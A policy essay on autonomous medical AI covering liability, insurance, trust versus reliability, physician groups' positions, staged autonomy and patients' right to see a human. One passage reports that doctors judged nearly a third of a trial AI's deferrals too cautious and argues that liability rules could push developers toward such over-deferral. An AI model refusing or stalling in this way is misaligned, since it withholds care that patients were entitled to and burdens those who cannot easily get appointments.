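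Abràmoff, whose company makes IDx-DR, thinks the creator of an autonomous AI should assume liability for its medical errors. This makes particular sense for retinal screening, because a primary care doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't correct the software's mistake, while the developer chose the training data and can fix the fault for everyone. The doctor would still be responsible for her own mistakes, such as using the software on patients it wasn't intended for or failing to refer someone the software had flagged.

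In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) proposed that the more autonomous the AI, the more liability would move from the supervising clinician and her institution to the developer, Medical Dialogues reports. The principle is sound, but nominal supervision is a poor measure of autonomy. A doctor who has 20 seconds to approve each prescription renewal has little control over the outcome. If she takes all the blame, the developer gets much of the benefit of autonomy without the liability. A court could instead ask whether she had the information, time and authority to catch the mistake.

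Making developers liable could make their systems too cautious. Patients can sue over a harmful prescription renewal, but they are unlikely to sue because the AI sent them to a doctor unnecessarily. Developers would therefore have a reason to make the AI defer too many cases to doctors. In Utah's trial, doctors already judged nearly a third of the AI's deferrals too cautious. Some extra caution may be worthwhile, but most of the burden would fall on patients who can't easily get an appointment.

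FDA approval could also weaken a patient's case. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state injury claims over devices that have passed the agency's strictest review, called premarket approval. Most AI devices have taken easier routes that give their makers less protection. If the FDA required premarket approval for autonomous prescribers, it would demand better evidence of safety but could make it harder for injured patients to recover money from the developer. Congress could avoid this by preserving those claims in any law that lets AI prescribe.

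### Insurance and payment

A promise to accept liability is worth little if the company can't pay. If one fault injured 500 people and each received $500,000, the total would be $250 million. UpDoc had raised $18 million when it announced its clearance. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, but a policy pays only up to its limit. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, advises doctors and clinics to examine their own exposure, since courts haven't settled how to divide liability between them and an AI company.

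Insurance premiums could also reflect how reliable a system is. If 1 renewal in 100,000 led to a $500,000 payout, the expected cost would be $5 per renewal. At 1 in 10,000 it would be $50, which could make a cheap service impossible to run. But many injured patients never sue, so a low premium may mean only that claims are rare. A single software fault could also produce hundreds of claims at once, a risk insurers don't usually face with doctors.

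Paying for the care is a separate difficulty. Health insurers mostly pay for services from licensed professionals, and an AI has no licence to bill under. Autonomous retinal screening has its own billing code, but codes for narrow tests won't easily cover an AI that manages a patient for months. ARPA-H has asked its teams to help work out how insurers could pay for such care.

Cheap autonomous care could raise total spending. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) describes a projection by the investment research firm PitchBook that AI will add a cumulative $5.9 trillion to American medical costs by the late 2030s by finding more illness and increasing demand for treatment. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, and some of the extra treatment would be worth having. PitchBook expects costs to fall only once payment depends on patients' outcomes. For example, a company paid for each prescription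 renewal would earn more by approving more of them, but if insurers paid it for controlling blood pressure instead, it would have a reason to notice when a dose was too low.

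## How much autonomy should an AI have when people trust it to different degrees?

Even if a regulator licenses an AI and an insurer pays for it, some patients will refuse to use it, and others will trust it more than they should. An AI's reliability should set the upper limit on what it may do alone. Patients who distrust the AI should be able to lower that limit for their own care, but no patient should be able to raise it because they trust the AI.

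### Four combinations of reliability and trust

In the table, software counts as reliable if a health service expects it to do no more harm than the best care patients would otherwise get. An earlier section proposed this standard.

| | People trust it | People don't trust it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Let it act alone, and keep checking that it deserves the trust | Offer it without pressure, publish its results and have a person explain them |
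| **Unreliable** | Stop it acting alone, even if patients like it | Stop it acting alone, and don't try to win people over |

Software is most dangerous when it is unreliable and people trust it, because they don't look for its mistakes. Distrust of unreliable software protects people, so a campaign to change their minds would do harm. Reliable software that people distrust does no direct damage, but patients miss out on its benefits. Publishing how patients fared is a better remedy than advertising, because it should persuade people only if the results are good. Advertising works just as well for bad software.

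One product can belong in different cells for different patients. The blood pressure software imagined earlier chose the right dose for 97% of ordinary patients but only 75% of those with kidney disease. A hospital might let it set doses on its own for ordinary patients, but a doctor should still approve each dose for patients with kidney disease, however much those patients like the software.

### What trust does to a screening test

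Suppose a health service offers an autonomous screening test to 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill. The test detects 87% of the ill people who take it, about the same share as IDx-DR detected in its trial. In a trusting population, 80% accept the test and 90% of those it refers attend their appointment. So 40 ill people take the test, about 35 are detected, and about 31 get treatment.

In a wary population, 40% of people accept the test and only half of those referred attend. Then 20 ill people take the test, which detects the illness in about 17, and about 9 get treatment. Better software would hardly help, because only 10 of them would get treatment even if the test were perfect.

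The table adds a worse test, with a sensitivity of 60%, and counts the ill people whom each test wrongly clears.

| Sensitivity | Population | Ill people found and treated | Ill people falsely reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | Trusting | 31 | 5 |
| 87% | Wary | 9 | 3 |
| 60% | Trusting | 22 | 16 |
| 60% | Wary | 6 | 8 |

Trust increases both the benefit and the harm, but in this example it increases the benefit more. This is because accepting the test exposes people to both, while attending an appointment helps only those the test has flagged. A company could therefore argue for promoting even the worse test, since 22 patients get treated when they trust it and only 6 when they are wary.

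Whether that argument works depends on what the patients would have done without the test. In the trusting population, 54% of the ill people who take the worse test get treatment (60% of 90%). If anyone it clears stops looking for a doctor, and more than 54% of these ill people would otherwise have got treatment, the test leaves them worse off as a group. It could therefore harm patients in a city with several specialists even if it helps those in a town with none.

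The example also shows that a human can be useful without checking the software's work. If a nurse phoned each wary patient flagged by the better test, and attendance rose from 50% to 80%, about 14 people would get treatment instead of 9. The attendance figures are invented, and 90% is probably optimistic. In the Rwandan eye-screening trial, only about half of the patients who immediately heard the software's result went to their appointment.

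### Should trust set the limit?

One argument for letting trust limit an AI's autonomy is based on patient consent. *Clearing the Fog* (Maccaro, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), a review of 73 studies of the ethics of AI-based medical devices, defines autonomy, in the ethical sense, as a person's right to make her own choice. A patient who doesn't trust software can refuse it, just as she can refuse an operation that would probably help her.

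Their definition of informed consent, however, comes from data protection and concerns the use of personal data. A patient could tick a box that lets software read her records without realising that no clinician will look at her case. To consent to autonomous care, she would need to know that, as well as how often the software is wrong for people like her and what other care she could have. Maccaro and colleagues also describe a study in which designers cared most about validating the algorithm, while clinicians and patients wanted some understanding of how it worked. Error rates alone may therefore not be enough for some patients.

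A patient's refusal justifies limiting an AI's autonomy only in that patient's own care. If a woman doesn't want software to adjust her dose, that is no reason to withhold it from another patient who does.

Trust may also affect how well an AI works, because a language model depends on what patients tell it. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate when it has all the relevant facts and 70% accurate when a patient leaves one out. If 10% of trusting patients leave something out, the AI is right for 92.5% of them. If 40% of wary patients do, it is right for only 85%. The effect could go the other way, since some people may find it easier to tell a machine than a person how much they drink.

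The need for legitimacy is also a reason to introduce AI slowly. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) that health systems should begin with modest uses. If they start with high-stakes care and something goes wrong before they have built trust, people will conclude that the technology isn't ready. A health service that imposed a good system on an unwilling public could lose it after one widely reported death. But the risk of a public backlash doesn't show how safe the system is.

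The opposing view is that only reliability should count. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, proposes allowing an AI to practise medicine only once it beats the median physician's quality standard and error rate in each area. Khosla has invested in medical AI, but this rule would also restrict companies whose products get poor results, even if patients love them.

This view is persuasive because a developer can make users trust something that doesn't deserve it, as one of the people interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues pointed out. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter similarly warned that people may trust AI too much because it seems so human. Adding a warm voice takes a company far less time than building a record of 30,000 safe decisions, which could take years.

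People can also withhold trust for poor reasons. The 12 participants in Nare and Jurewicz's experiment trusted a tablet less when no clinician was involved, although it was always right. When they used it alone, they rated their trust in it at 8.6 out of 10 if their symptoms clearly suggested a heart attack and 6.9 if the symptoms were ambiguous. A rule that tied autonomy to trust would have restricted a tool that made no mistakes.

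Supporters of the reliability view can account for candour by testing the software on patients who withhold information, and for adherence by counting how many patients get better rather than how many answers are correct. But they can't answer the argument from consent this way, because even perfect accuracy wouldn't entitle a clinic to treat someone who has refused. A patient's distrust should therefore limit what an AI does for that patient, in addition to the limits that reliability sets for everyone.

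The difficult case is a patient who could see a doctor but prefers to use software because it is quicker, even though it is somewhat more dangerous. Adults often take risks like this, and a health service might reasonably let her use the software to get an acne cream. It has much more reason to refuse if she wants a blood thinner, since a mistake could kill her and she probably can't judge the risk.

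### The case for keeping a physician

In June 2026, delegates at the AMA's annual meeting adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. They also opposed letting AI replace a physician's review when insurers decide which treatments to cover.

The AMA's August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is more flexible. It describes five lasting responsibilities for physicians, beginning with preserving trust through human connection. But the AMA says it doesn't aim to preserve every task physicians now perform, and it wants them to help decide which tasks technology can take on. The framework doesn't specify how reliable an AI must be to take over a task, so it is hard to know what evidence would satisfy the AMA.

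John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop". He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Most people probably wouldn't, and emergency care is a bad place to start giving AI autonomy. But the example is a much weaker argument against letting software renew a prescription for a cholesterol drug.

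The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, takes a similar position. In its June 2024 policy paper, reproduced by Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024) in *Annals On Call*, the college said AI should complement clinicians' decisions and not replace them. It also recommended telling patients, when possible, that AI is likely to be involved in their care. At the time, the college thought it was too early to judge the full implications of generative AI.

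The ACP kept the same basic stance in an August 2026 ethics paper, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). As RheumNow reports the wording, physicians who use AI should do so in a way that promotes their independent judgment and doesn't replace it. That is sensible advice for a doctor who uses AI, but it doesn't settle what to do for a patient who has no doctor.

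Both organisations represent people whose work is at stake, just as Khosla represents people who would profit from replacing it. Their argument is strongest for patients who distrust AI. A physician can get more of them to accept a test and return for treatment, as the nurse did in the screening example, and can take responsibility in a way that software can't. The argument is weaker for patients who would happily use reliable software, because a universal rule would make them wait for a signature they don't want.

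### Would AI-only care be second-class?

According to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Wachter thinks doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care, while AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI alone to give better care than doctors aided by AI.

When Tradeoffs asked Wachter whether wealthier patients would get human contact and poorer ones mostly AI, he called it a reasonable guess. He compared the basic level of care to flying coach, in that it would be safe and generally effective but not very personal. People who could afford it would pay for a human, perhaps without getting healthier. He saw nothing very wrong with that, because many people with poor insurance can't see a primary care doctor now and end up in the emergency department.

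If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, the wealthy would pay extra for human company and get slightly worse medicine. Wachter's view implies that poorer patients would get adequate care, which many of them lack today. It would be worse than either outcome if the software worked least well for the people who have to use it. Poorer patients often have several illnesses at once and incomplete records, which make an AI's task harder.

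Past discrimination could make this worse. Wachter cites a study from Atlanta in which white patients received more pain medicine than Black patients with the same fracture. Doctors made those decisions, and an AI trained on their records might repeat them for millions of people. He still expects AI to be better than people at finding and reducing such bias. He may be right, but only if somebody checks the results for each group.

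In The Nation (2026), doctors who treat poor patients argue that enthusiasts for AI are missing the main issues. Their patients are losing jobs, homes, hospitals and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An AI can renew a prescription for a man who has lost his insurance, but he may not be able to pay for the tablets.

Two-tier care would also make trust harder to measure. A patient with no other option may consult an AI every week without ever trusting it, so a health service would be wrong to treat her visits as a sign of approval or consent.

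### The argument from shortage

Wachter's main reason for accepting some autonomy is that there aren't enough doctors. He told Health Populi that primary care may be impossible to fix if a human must oversee everything. He cited a study finding that a primary care doctor would need about 27 hours a day to provide all recommended care and do the paperwork. He also recalled that 30 years ago people wondered how nurse practitioners could see patients without a doctor, and now they accept the practice.

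Doctronic's founders argue in Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) that the greatest risk is to keep relying on a system that can't meet demand. They have a financial interest in this view because their company sells an AI alternative, but the ACP (2024) has also said that AI could help with clinician shortages.

Even when a doctor's approval is free to the patient, it takes time the doctor could spend on other patients. If a clinic handles 500 renewals a month and a doctor spends three minutes on each, that takes 25 hours, enough for 75 appointments of 20 minutes. If the software is reliable, the clinic loses those appointments for very little benefit, but if it is unreliable, checking renewals may be the best use of the doctor's time.

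A shortage can't show which of these is true, because it doesn't make the software more accurate. But it does change what the software should be compared with, so a regulator could fairly allow a weaker product for people who would otherwise go without care.

If a regulator permits an autonomous AI because of a doctor shortage, it should limit that permission to the people who lack a doctor. A company that wins approval by pointing to rural towns with no doctor will want to sell the same product in cities, where it might replace better care. The regulator should also review the permission if the shortage ends.

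### Autonomy that expands in stages

The usual compromise is to give an AI more autonomy as the evidence improves. Zabolotnii and colleagues, whose three-stage scheme an earlier section described, say that each increase must depend on accumulated evidence, stable behaviour and the results of human review. They propose 16 measures to support these decisions, including the gap between the system's stated confidence and its accuracy, and the share of its actions that stay within its permitted role.

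Although the paper is about trust, none of its 16 measures covers whether patients or clinicians trust the system. Zabolotnii and colleagues treat trust as something engineers build into a system and then measure, which in this report's terms is closer to reliability. They haven't tested the measures on patients, set the scores an AI would need to move up a stage, or given an explicit rule for moving it back down.

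The override rate, which is the share of the AI's outputs that human reviewers change, could badly mislead a hospital. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers never change a correct one. Reviewers who catch every error would override 10% of the recommendations, those who catch half would override 5%, and those who approve everything would override none. If the hospital took a low override rate as evidence that the AI was ready for more autonomy, it would expand the AI's autonomy fastest where people trusted it too much.

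In the Stanford interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, most participants favoured starting with low-stakes tasks such as paperwork and scheduling before moving on to clinical ones. One said that an error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where a later visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room. Another described software that helps clinicians program brain implants. It cut the clinician's time from 15 minutes to 5, but the clinician still reviews the settings.

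The study reports the informed opinions of 20 people, none of whom took part as a patient. It didn't compare introducing AI gradually with any other approach, so it can't show that starting small produces better-calibrated trust. Its claim that no fully autonomous AI exists in clinical settings also overlooks retinal screening software.

It can be hard to tell which tasks are low stakes. One interviewee said that prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it, doesn't generally involve patient safety. That may be true of software that fills in the doctor's request. But software that decides for the insurer whether to approve the request could delay a cancer drug, which is why the AMA wants a physician to review such decisions.

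Starting with easy tasks may also lead patients and doctors to trust AI with harder ones before there is evidence that it can do them. Wachter hopes that AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into notes, will build trust for later uses. In KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), he similarly presents the driverless taxi company Waymo as a model of incremental trust. But a scribe's good notes are no evidence that an AI can prescribe, so a hospital should collect new evidence for each task.

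Hospitals should be able to withdraw an AI's autonomy easily. A hospital could make each permission expire after a year unless the evidence supports renewing it, which would put the burden of proof on the AI company rather than on doctors. The hospital could also withdraw autonomy if the AI harms someone or if doctors trust it more than its reliability justifies. For example, if supervising doctors began approving errors that the hospital had planted to test them, the hospital would know that its safeguard had failed, even if no patient had been harmed.

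Aránguiz Dias and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to disclose the level of autonomy a system is designed for, rather than the level they advertise. This would make it easier for outsiders to follow staged autonomy. A patient, for example, could find out whether a doctor approves each prescription, reviews a sample afterwards or reviews none.

### Adjusting autonomy to the patient

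A clinic could also vary the AI's autonomy by patient. The woman with high blood pressure might choose between letting the software change her dose and having a doctor approve each change. If she had kidney disease, she wouldn't get that choice, because the software isn't reliable enough for her. Neither the Stanford study nor Zabolotnii and colleagues tested an arrangement like this, so the case for it rests on the argument from consent rather than on test results.

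Giving an AI more autonomy with people who trust it more would be a mistake, because the patients who trust it most may also be the least likely to question a strange instruction. The same applies to clinicians. In the mammography experiment described earlier, the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. A hospital that gave the AI more freedom wherever staff seemed comfortable with it could remove checks from the people who most needed them.

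Letting patients choose would also distort the evidence. If only trusting patients let the AI act alone, its record would come from people who tell it more and follow its advice. Using the earlier figures, the clinic would see 92.5% accuracy and might then make autonomy the default for everyone, including wary patients, for whom accuracy is 85%. The clinic could avoid this by recording how much each patient trusted the AI at the start and reporting results separately by level of trust.

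### Is a right to a human real where clinicians are scarce?

Patients using Doctronic's service can ask for a doctor at any point. Many people would want that right wherever an AI acts alone, but its value depends on how many clinicians are available and how many patients ask for one.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 requests a month and its clinicians can handle 300. The AI takes every request from people who don't ask for a human, and passes 10% of those requests to a clinician.

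| Patients who ask for a human | Cases the AI passes on | Total for clinicians | Compared with capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 190 | 110 to spare |
| 200 | 80 | 280 | 20 to spare |
| 300 | 70 | 370 | 70 too many |
| 400 | 60 | 460 | 160 too many |

If 400 patients a month ask for a human, 960 people will be waiting after six months, which is more than three months' work for the clinicians. Some will give up and use the AI, and others will go without care. The clinic can honour the right to see a human only while most patients don't use it, so the right is harder to honour in places where fewer people trust AI.

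Autonomy can still make the right to see a human easier to exercise. Without the AI, all 1,000 patients would compete for 300 places. With it, the clinic can see everyone who wants a human, as long as it keeps its clinicians and no more than about 220 patients ask. If it used the AI as a reason to halve the number of clinicians, it could handle only 150 cases, and even 100 requests for a human would be too many.

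A clinic might not use the time this way. Wachter said his own health system would probably keep the time that AI scribes save, perhaps by adding a patient to each doctor's schedule. A rule would therefore have to protect spare capacity for any right that depends on it.

A meaningful right to see a human would include a deadline and no extra charge. Wachter imagines a patient who can see the AI now for free or wait a month for a human who charges $500. A patient without $500 has no real choice. The human must also have the time and authority to change the AI's decision. A nurse or pharmacist could settle many questions by phone. The clinic could also see the patients at greatest risk first.

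Even then, choosing a human may sometimes be riskier. In the invented figures from an earlier section, software caused 34 serious harms per 10,000 patients a year, compared with 38 for a doctor after a long wait. A clinic with figures like these should tell a wary patient about them before she joins the queue for a doctor, and let her join it if she still wants to.
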